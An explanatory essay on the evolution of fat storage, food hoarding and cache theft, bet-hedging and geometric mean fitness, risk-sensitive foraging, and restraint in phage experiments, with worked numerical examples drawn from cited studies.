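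They consider an animal that usually has to forage among predators but occasionally meets a glut, such as a tree in fruit. During the glut it can fatten quickly and safely. Afterwards it rests in safety and lives off the fat until it has to forage again. Let A be its death rate in normal conditions, and R(y) its death rate while resting with an amount of fat y. Predators do not add to R(y), but ill health from carrying too much fat does. A little more fat lengthens the rest, and the animal spends that extra time dying at the rate R(y) instead of A. Eating more therefore improves its chances as long as R(y) is below A, and it should stop at the level y* where

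R(y*) = A.

Suppose the normal death rate is 2% a month, mostly from predators. The animal should then fatten to the weight y*, at which ill health alone would kill it at 2% a month. In nature it stays at y* only briefly, because it burns off the fat as it rests. If the glut never ends and the animal follows the same rule, it stays at y* permanently. It then dies at 2% a month from the effects of fat, even though no predators are left.

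This also means that an animal that tolerates fat better will not necessarily live longer when food is always plentiful. If fat does less harm, the animal has to gain more of it before R(y) reaches A. In some versions of the model, making fat less harmful slightly increased the number of deaths from fat.

McNamara and colleagues raise a difficulty for applying the model to people. Hunter-gatherers are rarely obese, so it is hard to see how selection could have acted on body weights that almost nobody reached. They reply that the model illustrates an idea and need not match human history exactly. That is a fair defence of the mechanism but leaves open how much human obesity the mechanism explains. The argument is more straightforward for captive and domestic animals, which they also discuss. In either case, the mismatch requires only occasional gluts and costly foraging, not a history of famine.

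### Who recovers a hoard?

Storing food outside the body avoids some of the disadvantages of fat. Small birds in winter need enough fat to survive the night, but during the day they need to be light enough to escape predators. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, points out that a bird with hidden food can stay lean for most of the day and fatten quickly in the late afternoon. But another animal may get to the hidden food first.

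*Food hoarding* (Brodin 2019) describes two main ways hoarders deal with this risk. Larder hoarders keep all their food in one or a few places, which they can guard. Scatter hoarders spread it over many sites, often with a single item in each. A nutcracker may hide tens of thousands of nuts in a year, too many to guard, so selection might seem to favour animals that store nothing and eat what others have hidden.

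*Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* (Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021) summarizes Andersson and Krebs's 1978 result that scatter hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely to recover their caches than other foragers are to find them. A short calculation shows how much more likely they have to be.

Suppose that several animals forage over the same ground and one of them hides a seed. Hiding it costs c, because the animal gives up a meal and spends time and energy. The seed is worth b to whichever animal eats it in winter. The owner finds it with probability p, and each neighbour with probability q. The owner can expect to gain pb − c, and a neighbour that hides nothing can expect qb. The owner does better than the neighbour if

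pb − c > qb, or p − q > c/b.

If the owner is no more likely than a given neighbour to find the seed, p equals q and the condition fails however valuable the seed is. Suppose the seed is always found by one of ten animals, the owner or one of nine neighbours, and the owner is three times as likely to find it as any single neighbour. Then p is 3/12 and q is 1/12. The difference is 1/6, so the seed has to be worth more than six times what the owner gives up to hide it.

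This condition compares the hoarder with its immediate neighbours, which makes sense if their offspring compete for the same few places. If the population consists of many flocks whose young mix widely, most animals that store nothing never come near this hoarder's seeds, and hoarding spreads whenever pb > c. Without a recovery advantage, an owner in a flock of ten finds its own seed one time in ten, so b has to exceed 10c. In a flock of four, b only has to exceed 4c, and hoarding birds often winter in small flocks. The condition pb > c may help to explain why hoarding evolved without a recovery advantage in a 1998 model by Smulders, described in *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001).

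Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, surveyed published measurements and found that thieves often take 2 to 30% of caches a day. At a steady 2% a day, only 13% of a hoard remains after 100 days. At 30%, less than 3% remains after ten. Real hoards may last longer, since thieves probably find the easiest caches first. But most rodent studies find that owners are only two to four times as likely to recover a cache as an animal that did not make it. Some birds do much better. Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye (1988), in *Finding Hidden Caches*, describe birds that dug for hidden pinyon seeds and left the seed coats beside the holes where they found seeds. Early in the year, before rodents had begun to find the caches, about two in three attempts succeeded, far more than random searching would produce.

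Vander Wall and Jenkins proposed that hoarders tolerate theft because they are thieves themselves. If animals with overlapping ranges all steal from one another, each replaces what it loses from its neighbours' stores. This could explain how hoarders survive heavy losses, but in the calculation above, stolen food helps a storer and a non-storer equally. A storer still needs to gain at least as much from its own seeds as it loses by storing them. The proposal also implies that animals should put more effort into stealing than into preventing theft, and chickadees do not fit this well. *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) reports that the birds used all the available sites equally when alone, but hid food out of sight when a familiar flock member was watching. It concludes that they try to limit theft by group members and strangers alike.

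Guarding the food is another solution, and it seems to become more common with crowding. Mahoney and Pasch compared species across the mammals in *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals* and found larders more often in species living at high densities or in cold climates. In a long-term record of one species of red squirrel, animals put more into their larders when the population was dense, but climate made no difference. Thieves also seem to prefer a place they can defend. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* compared five rodent species and found that most moved some of the seeds they stole from scattered caches into larders.

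### Rank and theft

Some animals in a flock cannot steal from others. Brodin and colleagues modelled a winter flock with one dominant and one subordinate bird, each with its own part of the trees. The dominant can feed in the subordinate's part, but the subordinate cannot feed in the dominant's.

The subordinate's best hoard follows from a short piece of calculus. Let h be the number of items it stores and h₀ the food it would find in winter without storing, measured in the same items. The work and danger of storing reduce its survival by a factor e^(−kh), where k sets the cost per item. It eats a share m of the total, and m is smaller if the dominant steals more. If survival rises in proportion to food eaten, its fitness is

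F = m(h₀ + h)e^(−kh).

The slope of F with respect to h is m[1 − k(h₀ + h)]e^(−kh), which is zero when

h = 1/k − h₀.

The best amount to store does not depend on the share m. If 1/k is 40,000 items and the trees supply 10,000, the subordinate should store 30,000 whether the dominant steals a tenth of its food or half. Theft lowers the subordinate's chance of surviving, but in this model the dominant takes the same fraction of stored and natural food, so theft does not change how much the subordinate should store. If the trees alone supply more than 1/k, the subordinate should store nothing.

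The dominant bird has less reason to store food than the subordinate. In the model's baseline, which used figures based on hoarding tits, the dominant did best by storing nothing and stealing if both birds were equally able to find the subordinate's caches. When the subordinate was four times as likely as the dominant to find its own caches, the dominant's best hoard rose to about 23,000 items and the subordinate's to about 32,000. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking birds refrain from storing, and they take this as a sign that real hoarders are better at finding their own caches than other birds are.

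In the model, the dominant bird stored almost as much as the subordinate if winters were reliably harsh. If a winter turned out worse than the birds had prepared for, the dominant spent more of the winter stealing. When the paper appeared, the modellers knew of no tests of either prediction.

### Irregular seed crops

Many of the trees that supply animals' seed caches produce a huge crop in some years and very little in others. This pattern, called masting, affects both the number of thieves and the cost of hiding a seed. Zwolak and colleagues based a model on European beech and yellow-necked mice. In autumn, each mouse eats seeds up to a threshold number and hides the rest. In winter, it recovers its own caches and steals from others. They looked for the threshold that no mutant with a different one could beat.

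In the model, the average seed crop stayed constant and only the share that fell in mast years varied. As the crop became more uneven, the mice hid a larger share of their seeds. Lean years reduced the population, so fewer mice were around to steal hidden seeds when a large crop arrived. Each mouse could also gather far more than it could turn into offspring at once, because breeding in the model rises with food but levels off. If one portion of seeds supports 50% of the maximum number of young, two portions support 67%. Going from nine portions to ten raises the figure only from 90% to 91%, so a mouse that hides the tenth portion gives up very little. The hidden seeds then help it breed in a season when food is scarce. Because growth multiplies from season to season, an improvement in a lean season raises long-term growth more than the same improvement in a rich one.

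In the model, hoarding evolved when the crop was very uneven, even if owners had only a small advantage in finding their caches. This goes beyond the 1978 condition, which treats the chance of theft and what an animal gives up to store food as fixed. The model's parameters came from one kind of mouse and one kind of tree, although the main patterns held when the modellers varied them. Field evidence offers some support. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* reports that Eurasian red squirrels placed their caches densely around their nest trees in 2008 and 2011, when there was enough food to satisfy all their competitors. The study's equations imply that squirrels should space their caches more widely in poor years, because that makes theft less profitable.

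### Conditions for storage

These cases suggest a rough test for whether a store will pay. Let c be what the owner gives up to store a unit of food, and b what that unit is worth in a shortage. Storage pays when

b × v × s × l × p > c,

where v is the chance that a shortage comes, s the fraction of the store that has not decayed or gone on upkeep, l the chance that the owner is still alive, and p the chance that the owner gets the food and a thief does not. For a reserve inside the body, p is close to 1. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them can make storage worthless.

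Zwolak and colleagues assume that 36% of mice survive each four-month season, so l is 0.36. If a seed is worth ten times its cost in a hungry winter, and v is 0.5, s is 0.8 and p is 0.25, the expected return from hiding it is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.36 times the cost, so the mouse should eat it. If winters were always hungry, the return would double to 0.72, which is still too little. If the mouse were also twice as good at finding its caches, the return would be 1.44, and the mouse would do better to hide the seed.

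A larger store is also useless if the period of plenty ends before an animal can fill it, as Batta and Stephens point out. In their simulation, greater capacity helped only agents that ate beyond their immediate needs and moved little, and only where food was seasonal and uncertain.

A longer life does not always favour storage, because it can change more than one of these terms. When Zwolak and colleagues raised the mice's survival through autumn, the mice evolved to hide more seeds, since a mouse that hid seeds was more likely to live to eat them. When they raised survival in winter or summer, the mice evolved to hide fewer, because more mice were alive at the start of the next mast year. That left fewer seeds for each mouse and more mice to steal the hidden ones.

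## When does selection favour caution, and when a gamble?

Lean seasons counted for more than rich ones in the model of seed-hiding mice, because growth multiplies from season to season. For the same reason, selection can favour a variant that leaves fewer offspring on average, but a steadier number from year to year, when bad years hit most of its bearers together. When luck differs independently between individuals, the variant with the higher average usually wins, and an animal about to starve may do best by gambling.

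### Growth over many generations

Brandon's two organisms left the same average number of offspring, but a variable type can lose to a steady one even when its average is higher. Suppose that parents of both types die after breeding, and that good and bad years are equally likely. The variable type leaves 3 offspring per parent in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, an average of 1.6, while the steady type leaves 1.2 every year.

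A good year and a bad year together multiply the variable type's numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, whichever comes first. They multiply the steady type's numbers by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A type that changed by the same factor every year would need a factor of √0.6, or about 0.77, to end up where the variable type does. That figure is the variable type's geometric mean fitness. For fitnesses w₁ to wₙ over n generations, it is

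(w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n).

If each type starts with 1,000 individuals and five of the next ten years are good, the variable type ends with 78 and the steady type with about 6,200. A single year with a fitness of zero would end a lineage, however well it did in other years.

The average of 1.6 is correct, but it is not the usual outcome. Over all possible ten-year runs of weather, the variable type multiplies 110-fold on average. More than half of that average comes from the one run in 1,024 in which every year is good and the population multiplies 59,049-fold. The variable type finishes ahead of the steady type in only 17% of ten-year runs, and in fewer than one in 1,000 hundred-year runs.

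If each individual's luck is instead independent of the others', then each year about half of the variable type in a large population leave 3 offspring and half leave 0.2, so the type grows by a factor of 1.6. After ten years, 1,000 individuals become about 110,000, far more than the steady type.

### How much of the bad luck must be shared?

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it gives up some average fitness to reduce the variance between generations. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, show that its success depends on the mean and variance of individual fitness and on the correlation in fitness between individuals. If individual fitness has variance σ² and the fitnesses of two bearers of a variant in the same year have correlation ρ, the fitness of the variant as a whole has variance ρσ². The correlation is 1 if all bearers do well or badly together, and 0 if their luck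 is independent.

This makes it possible to find the point at which the steady type overtakes the variable one. The variable type's individual fitness is always 1.4 above or below its average, so σ² is 1.4² = 1.96. If d is the distance of the whole type's fitness from 1.6 in a good or bad year, then d² = 1.96ρ, and a good and a bad year together multiply its numbers by

(1.6 + d)(1.6 − d) = 2.56 − 1.96ρ.

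The steady type's figure is 1.44, so the two figures are equal when the correlation ρ is about 0.57. At that correlation, about 88% of the variable type do well in a good year and 12% in a bad one. At lower correlations, selection favours the variable type.

*A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d* discusses how young worms choose between two paths of development. If each worm's luck is independent, all worms with the same information should make the same choice, the one with the best average result. If all the worms share the same luck, no potential gain justifies a choice that could wipe out the whole population. Most natural risks lie somewhere between these extremes, as the paper points out.

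Spreading eggs among nests is a weaker example of hedging than it seems. Starrfelt and Kokko compare a mother that lays two eggs in one nest with a mother that lays one in each of two nests. Each nest floods with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Both mothers average one surviving offspring, but the first always has none or two. Among 1,000 mothers of either kind, the total number of survivors will be close to 1,000, so even a small disadvantage of using a second nest can outweigh the benefit of spreading the eggs. Starrfelt and Kokko also discuss a study of frogs in which females that spawned in several nests had more offspring on average, which is enough to explain the habit without hedging.

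### Playing safe and producing variety

A lineage can hedge by making each individual less vulnerable or by making individuals differ. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate both with an annual plant that faces wet and dry years in equal numbers and cannot tell which is coming. Their figures, expressed as seeds per plant, are:

| Plant type | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
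| Dry-year specialist | 100 | 58 | 79 | 76.2 |
| Wet-year specialist | 60 | 100 | 80 | 77.5 |
| Generalist | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Mixture of specialists | 77.6 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger. It has the lowest average in the table, but it replaces either specialist because it never has a very bad year. A plant of the mixed type is a diversified bet-hedger. Whatever the weather, 44% of its offspring develop as dry-year specialists and the rest as wet-year specialists. Each offspring takes a large risk, but the type as a whole does almost equally well every year, and it replaces the generalist too. Its advantage is only about 1% a generation, but if the two types start out equal in number, it outnumbers the generalist by more than three to one after 100 generations.

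The generalist reduces σ² and the mixture reduces ρ. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two strategies as ends of a continuum, since a plant can do some of each. If a plant could detect what kind of year was coming, selection would favour developing to suit that year over either strategy.

### How many seeds should germinate?

Dan Cohen's 1966 model of seed dormancy is the classic example of diversified hedging. An annual plant produces seeds that have no cue to the coming weather. A year is good with probability p, and in a good year each seed that germinates leaves Y new seeds. In a bad year, every seed that germinates dies without leaving any. Seeds that stay dormant survive to the next year with probability s. The model is used to find the fraction g of seeds that should germinate.

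In a good year, the number of seeds multiplies by gY + (1 − g)s. In a bad year, only the dormant seeds contribute, and the factor is (1 − g)s. The logarithm of geometric mean fitness is then

p log[gY + (1 − g)s] + (1 − p) log[(1 − g)s].

Increasing g helps in good years and hurts in bad ones. The two effects balance when

p(Y − s)/[gY + (1 − g)s] = (1 − p)/(1 − g),

which gives

g = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

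This holds if pY is greater than s. Otherwise germinating doesn't pay even on average.

Suppose that 60% of years are good, a germinating seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. The best fraction to germinate is (6 − 0.8)/(10 − 0.8), or about 57%. Of 1,000 seeds, about 565 germinate. In a good year they leave 5,650 seeds, and about 350 dormant seeds survive, for a total of about 6,000. In a bad year only the 350 dormant seeds remain. Over many years the population grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If all 1,000 seeds germinated, they would leave 10,000 in a good year. The average across good and bad years would be 6,000, compared with about 3,740 for the hedging plant, but the lineage would die out in its first bad year.

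The fraction of seeds that should stay dormant is 1 − g = (1 − p) × Y/(Y − s), which is proportional to the frequency of bad years, 1 − p. A plant that maximized its average would keep no seeds dormant as long as pY exceeded s. These predictions differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them.

### Why choosing at random can win

Hedging doesn't require seeds or any other dormant stage. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models individuals that each choose once between actions *a* and *b*, then reproduce and die. Each inherits a probability *f* of choosing *a*. If *a* leaves *x* offspring and *b* leaves *y* in a given year, a large group of individuals with the same *f* multiplies by *fx* + (1 − *f*)*y*. Selection favours the value of *f* with the highest long-run average of log[*fx* + (1 − *f*)*y*].

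Suppose that in 60% of years a leaves 3 offspring and b leaves none, and that in the other 40% the results are reversed. An individual that always chooses a has the best average, 1.8 offspring, but a population of such individuals dies out the first time conditions turn against them. For a group that chooses a with probability f, the quantity to maximize is

0.6 log(3f) + 0.4 log[3(1 − f)].

Its slope is zero when 0.6/f = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6. The individuals that spread choose a 60% of the time, as often as a is the right choice, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The group then grows by a factor of about 1.53 a year. With f at 0.9, it would grow by a factor of only 1.12, although the arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factors would be higher.

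A later simulation shows that a strategy can outgrow its rivals for many generations and then die out. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) simulated animals that nest either in a valley, which is best when the sun shines, or on a plateau, which is best when it rains. The chance of sun was 75%. The types differed in how often they chose the valley, and each started with 10 individuals. After 13 generations without rain, the animals that always chose the valley numbered nearly 16 million, about 500 times as many as those that chose it 75% of the time. Rain in the next generation killed every animal of the always-valley type. By generation 25, the type that matched the chance of sun by choosing the valley 75% of the time had reached 174 million, and the type that chose it 90% of the time had reached 7 million.

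Exact matching is best only when the wrong choice leaves no offspring, or under another particular combination of payoffs. In the 60–40 example, if the wrong choice left 1 offspring, the best value of f would rise to 0.7. If it left 2, every individual should choose a. Random choice also loses its advantage when each individual's conditions are independent of the others', because a large group then grows at its average rate, which is highest when everyone chooses a.

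The model may explain why many people, when asked to predict repeated throws of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, guess heads on about 60% of the throws. They are right 52% of the time, but would be right 60% of the time if they always guessed heads. Brennan and Lo note that researchers have observed the same habit in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and suggest it has an ancient origin.

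One person's coin guesses don't put a whole population at risk, so the explanation works only if a tendency that evolved under shared risks carries over to independent ones. *To maximize or randomize?*, which tested the theory on people playing for independent outcomes, suggests that people may not be able to tell the two kinds of risk apart, which would explain the carry-over. A simple learning rule that many animals share could also produce matching, so finding matching in several species doesn't settle why it evolved.

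### Hedging in the laboratory

Hedging has evolved in two laboratory experiments, one that tested Cohen's prediction directly and another that produced a new hedging mechanism. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) took a fungus whose spores may germinate or stay dormant and exposed it to five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred. If selection maximized average fitness, dormancy should have disappeared wherever the probability of a bad year was below 0.5. If it maximized geometric mean fitness, dormancy should have evolved in proportion to the frequency of bad years.

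The results matched the predictions of the geometric mean model. The experiment followed 88 independently evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages, and the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years. The lineages began with different amounts of dormancy, which rose in some and fell in others, as predicted. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a general decline in the spores or to a side effect that always pushed dormancy in the same direction.

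Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues watched a new form of hedging appear in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (*Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, 2009). They kept 12 lines alternately in still and shaken broth for 16 rounds. At the end of each round, they discarded the common type and started the next round with a single colony that looked different from the previous founder. A lineage could therefore survive only if it kept producing colonies that looked new.

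Most lines did this by acquiring a new mutation each round. In two of the 12 lines, a strain evolved that switched at random between cells with and without an outer capsule, and so produced two kinds of colony without further mutation. Both strains lasted for the seven remaining rounds. One of them differed from its original ancestor by nine mutations, and the last was enough to make its immediate ancestor switch. When the researchers repeated the round from that immediate ancestor, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts, compared with none of 138 from the original ancestor. The final mutation also caused switching in the original ancestor, but it brought no benefit without the earlier mutations.

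Founding each round from one colony was also essential. A switching strain constantly produces cells that don't suit the current conditions, which is normally a disadvantage. Beaumont and colleagues removed that disadvantage by carrying over only one type, so the switcher didn't have to compete with others after the transfer. They concluded that without this step, faster-growing strains that did not switch would have eliminated it. When they put the switching strain through the regime again but ignored the variants it produced by switching, switching no longer protected the lineage from being discarded, and new mutants drove it extinct every time.

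### Evidence from nature

Hedging is harder to demonstrate outside the laboratory, because a trait may vary for reasons other than hedging. Simons (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*. According to a news report, *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'* (2011), he judged it weak because only 12 of the 100 papers he examined showed that the supposed hedge was adaptive.

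*Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists Simons's six categories of evidence for bet-hedging, ranked by strength. The weakest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The next three show that the environment varies in the relevant way, that the trait's variability has a genetic basis, and that the variants differ in fitness. The two strongest are an experiment showing an advantage in geometric mean fitness and a match between the amount of hedging and the amount theory predicts. The later categories are difficult to reach, as the fly paper illustrates. Flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and strains from Finland and Kenya differ in how variable this attraction is, as one might expect from their climates. This evidence reaches the third category, but the paper does not establish that the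 flies' preferences affect their fitness.

Desert plants come closer to a full test. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (Cuello, Gremer and colleagues, 2019) uses 30 years of rainfall and seed data to calculate, for each of ten species, the germination fraction that no mutant could beat. Its model extends Cohen's by including competition among seedlings. The predictions accounted for 69% of the variation among species, although they were usually higher than the observed fractions. Species with better seed survival germinated less, which agrees with Cohen's formula.

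In Cohen's model, raising the yield Y increases the best germination fraction, but the species that benefited most from wet years germinated less. Cuello and colleagues suggest that these species may do worse in dry years. The model cannot represent differences in how species do in dry years, because it assumes that all germinated seeds fail in a bad year.

The microalga *Haematococcus pluvialis* is a recent candidate for bet hedging. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* that genetically identical cells split reversibly into mobile and non-mobile forms.

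### Where the geometric mean can mislead

The geometric mean describes growth in a large population over a long time. Real populations are finite, and chance can decide a contest before the long-term rates have any effect. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, modelled this with random variation in the environment, in reproduction and in which form each individual takes. They found that the same hedge could be harmful in a small population and beneficial in a large one. This reversal occurred for both conservative and diversified hedging, and with realistic figures for a poppy that spreads out its germination and for *Salmonella* bacteria, some of which survive antibiotics.

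Selection may favour a gamble in a small population when disasters are rare. In a population of 20, a new variant that spreads by chance takes about 40 generations to replace its rivals, and most variants disappear much sooner. If a disastrous year comes once in 100 generations on average, about two-thirds of 40-generation periods contain none. A variant that hedges against disaster therefore usually reproduces less in ordinary years and gets nothing in return. Replacement takes longer in a larger population, so a disaster is more likely to come before it is complete.

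A high geometric mean also doesn't guarantee a high chance of survival over a given period. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and had a geometric mean of 0.95, so all of them would eventually die out. A population that shrank by exactly 5% each generation would fall below one individual within 100 generations. When the growth rate fluctuated more around the same geometric mean, a larger share of populations were still alive after 100 generations, because a few had a run of good years. Steady decline is therefore the worse option for a lineage heading for extinction, and a hungry animal can face the same problem in a single day.

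### Gambling before nightfall

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by nightfall to survive until morning. A safe place reliably supplies 8 units, and a risky one supplies 12 or 4 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird will die if it chooses the safe place and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. If the safe place supplied 11 units and the risky one 15 or 7, the bird should choose the safe place, because it would then be certain to survive.

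Under what behavioural ecologists call the energy-budget rule, an animal should choose the more variable option when its expected intake falls short of its needs, and the steadier option when its expected intake exceeds them. The rule also applies when a day's food consists of many small finds and the total follows a bell curve. If a bird needs 10 units to survive and finds 8 on average, its chance of reaching 10 is about 2% with a standard deviation of 1 and 31% with a standard deviation of 4. If it finds 12 on average, the same increase in variability lowers its chance of survival from 98% to 69%.

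Experiments have given the rule mixed support. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds, a choice between a fixed and a variable number of seeds. The birds tended to prefer the variable number when they could not expect to meet their needs, and the fixed number when they could. But a 1996 review by Alejandro Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that the effect of hunger was less consistent than the rule predicts. It also found that animals usually avoided variation in the amount of food but preferred variation in how long they had to wait for it.

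An animal may prefer a variable wait for food for reasons unrelated to survival. Suppose it values each item by dividing its size by the wait. One unit of food after a fixed 10-second wait is then worth 0.1, while the same unit with an equal chance of a 2-second or 18-second wait is worth about 0.28 on average. Such an animal prefers the variable wait whether or not it is hungry.

Selection can also favour gambling in an animal that is in no danger of starving, if a little extra food greatly increases its breeding. Suppose the number of offspring equals the square of the food gathered. A safe 3 units produces 9 offspring, while an even chance of 1 or 5 units produces 1 or 25, for an average of 13. Selection favours the gamble if each animal's luck is independent. If all animals of the type win or lose together, the geometric mean of their offspring numbers across generations is √(1 × 25)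 = 5, and selection favours the safe option. In simulations by Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), reported in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, risk-prone behaviour evolved in "fine-grained" environments, where individuals' fortunes are less closely correlated.

### When a reserve replaces a hedge

Storing food can be a form of caution, but it often evolves without lowering average fitness. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes insurance, which raises an individual's average success, from hedging, which lowers it. Small birds in winter carry more fat as insurance when temperatures vary more or food is less certain. Too little fat is more dangerous than too much, so each bird gains from carrying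 a surplus even if no other bird faces the same shortage.

Whether a larger reserve is insurance or a hedge depends on how common hard winters are. Suppose a bird needs 8 units of fat to survive a mild winter and 12 to survive a severe one, and each unit it carries lowers its chance of survival by 3 percentage points because of predators. A bird with 8 units has a 76% chance of surviving a mild winter and no chance of surviving a severe one. A bird with 12 units has a 64% chance in either. If half of all winters are severe, the leaner bird's average chance is 38%, so the larger reserve is insurance, and selection favours it even when each bird's luck is independent of the others'.

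If only one winter in ten is severe, the lean bird averages 68%, against the fat bird's 64%. Selection then favours lean birds if severe conditions hit individuals separately, for example in different valleys. If they hit the whole population at once, no lean birds are left after the first severe winter. The extra 4 units are then a conservative hedge. In the model by Haaland and colleagues, hedging similarly made the best trait more cautious than insurance alone did.

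An existing reserve also changes which risks are worth taking. The bird that needs 10 units by nightfall can use its fat to make up a shortfall. Suppose the safe place still supplies 8 units and the risky one now supplies 13 or 4, for an average of 8.5. With less than 2 units of usable fat, the bird should gamble, because the safe food isn't enough. With between 2 and 6 units, it should play safe. With 6 or more, it survives the night even if the gamble fails, so it can take the option with the higher average. As an animal's reserves grow, it can therefore become more cautious and then less so.

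Dormant seeds can similarly replace another hedge, late germination. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) extends Cohen's model to plants that must also choose when in the season to germinate. Early seedlings leave more seeds but die in years when good conditions arrive late. In one version, every year is good enough for late seedlings, early seedlings leave three times as many seeds as late ones if they survive, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If late seedlings leave 5 seeds each and early ones survive in 60% of years, a plant with no dormant seeds should have 40% of its seedlings emerge early. If only a fifth of its seeds germinate each year, the best share rises to 69%. If only a tenth germinate, all of them should take the risk of emerging early, because the seeds still in the soil protect the lineage if the seedlings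 die.

The substitution doesn't work in the other direction. Ten Brink and colleagues found that plants forced to germinate late needed more dormancy, because late seedlings leave fewer seeds and the lineage gains less from germinating in a good year. Suppose that 40% of years are now bad for all seedlings, and that early seedlings always survive in the other years. Cohen's formula then gives a best dormant fraction of 43% if every seedling emerges early and leaves 15 seeds, and 49% if every seedling emerges late and leaves 5.

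## When does selection favour restraint?

A plant whose seeds lie dormant gives up some growth this year, but its own descendants benefit when a bad year comes. An animal that leaves food uneaten may lose it to a rival. Restraint of this second kind therefore tends to disappear from a mixed population, even where every member would do better if all were restrained. In experiments with bacteria and the viruses that infect them, it has persisted under some conditions.

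### The tragedy of the commons

Suppose consumers live in pairs and each pair shares a patch of food. Two restrained consumers make the food last and leave 3 offspring each. Two rapacious ones exhaust it early and leave 2 each. In a mixed pair, the rapacious consumer takes most of the food and leaves 4 offspring, while the restrained one leaves 1. A consumer therefore leaves one more offspring by being rapacious, whichever partner it has. If pairs form at random, the rapacious type takes over and the average falls to 2 offspring, compared with 3 in a wholly restrained population. Biologists call this a tragedy of the commons, after herders who overgraze a shared pasture. The larvae that evolved to feed faster in crowded vials also gained at their neighbours' expense.

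In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals evolve to hold back for the good of their group. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, cite two of his critics, John Maynard Smith and George Williams, for the point that rapacious individuals displace prudent ones within a group even when the group suffers. Individuals usually reproduce and die much faster than groups do, so rapacity has time to spread before a group dies out. The debate revived in the 2000s, when several biologists interpreted new experiments on viruses as support for Wynne-Edwards.

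### Viruses in 192 wells

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published the best known of these experiments in 2006. They grew *E. coli* in 192 small wells together with T4, a virus that infects bacteria (a phage). T4 multiplies inside a bacterium and then bursts it. Once the phages in a well have killed all the bacteria, they can't reproduce, and they disappear unless some of them reach another well that still has bacteria. Bacteria from elsewhere can later recolonize the empty well. Both species can persist across the network of wells as long as the wells don't all empty at the same time.

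The researchers moved small samples between wells. "Prudent" phages came to dominate when migrants could go only to neighbouring wells, while "rapacious" phages evolved when migrants could go to any well. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when the two shared bacteria, but prudent phages were more productive when they had the bacteria to themselves.

Eshelman and colleagues (2010) later traced the difference to mutations in a single gene, rI, in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*. The mutations made T4 more virulent and were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive. T4 normally bursts its host after about 25 minutes, but it can wait much longer if a second phage infects the same cell. The rI protein is the main trigger for this delay. A second infection is a sign that phages are becoming common relative to bacteria,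 so there may be few new hosts outside. A phage that can't delay leaves early and reaches the remaining bacteria first, and the bacteria in its well die out sooner.

### Who inherits a depleted patch?

Suppose a rapacious mutant appears in a well of prudent phages. It takes over the well, kills the bacteria quickly and leaves fewer phages behind than the prudent type would have. If phages can migrate to any other well, some mutants land among prudent phages and displace them too. The mutant lineage has used up the bacteria in one well but can keep exploiting wells that prudent phages have not yet exhausted.

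If migrants can reach only neighbouring wells, the mutants mostly arrive in wells that their own relatives have exhausted or soon will. Prudent phages still lose to mutants in any well they share, but those further away keep their bacteria for longer and produce more phages, so they are more likely to reach the next well that bacteria recolonize.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a 2015 review, describes a similar process in parasites generally. Highly virulent parasites infect so many nearby hosts that most infected hosts end up next to other infected hosts, an effect called self-shading. Milder parasites leave more uninfected hosts within reach. A cluster of virulent infections may also die out before it reaches a new group of hosts. Most models therefore predict lower virulence where parasites or hosts move less. *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially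 migratory populations* (2025) modelled seasonal migration and found a corresponding result, that virulence rose when migration became less demanding for hosts.

Limited movement alone doesn't produce restraint, as Nahum and colleagues showed with three strains of *E. coli* that compete as in rock–paper–scissors. A toxin-producing strain kills a sensitive one, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces nearby producers sooner. Sensitive cells can then spread and displace the resistant strain.

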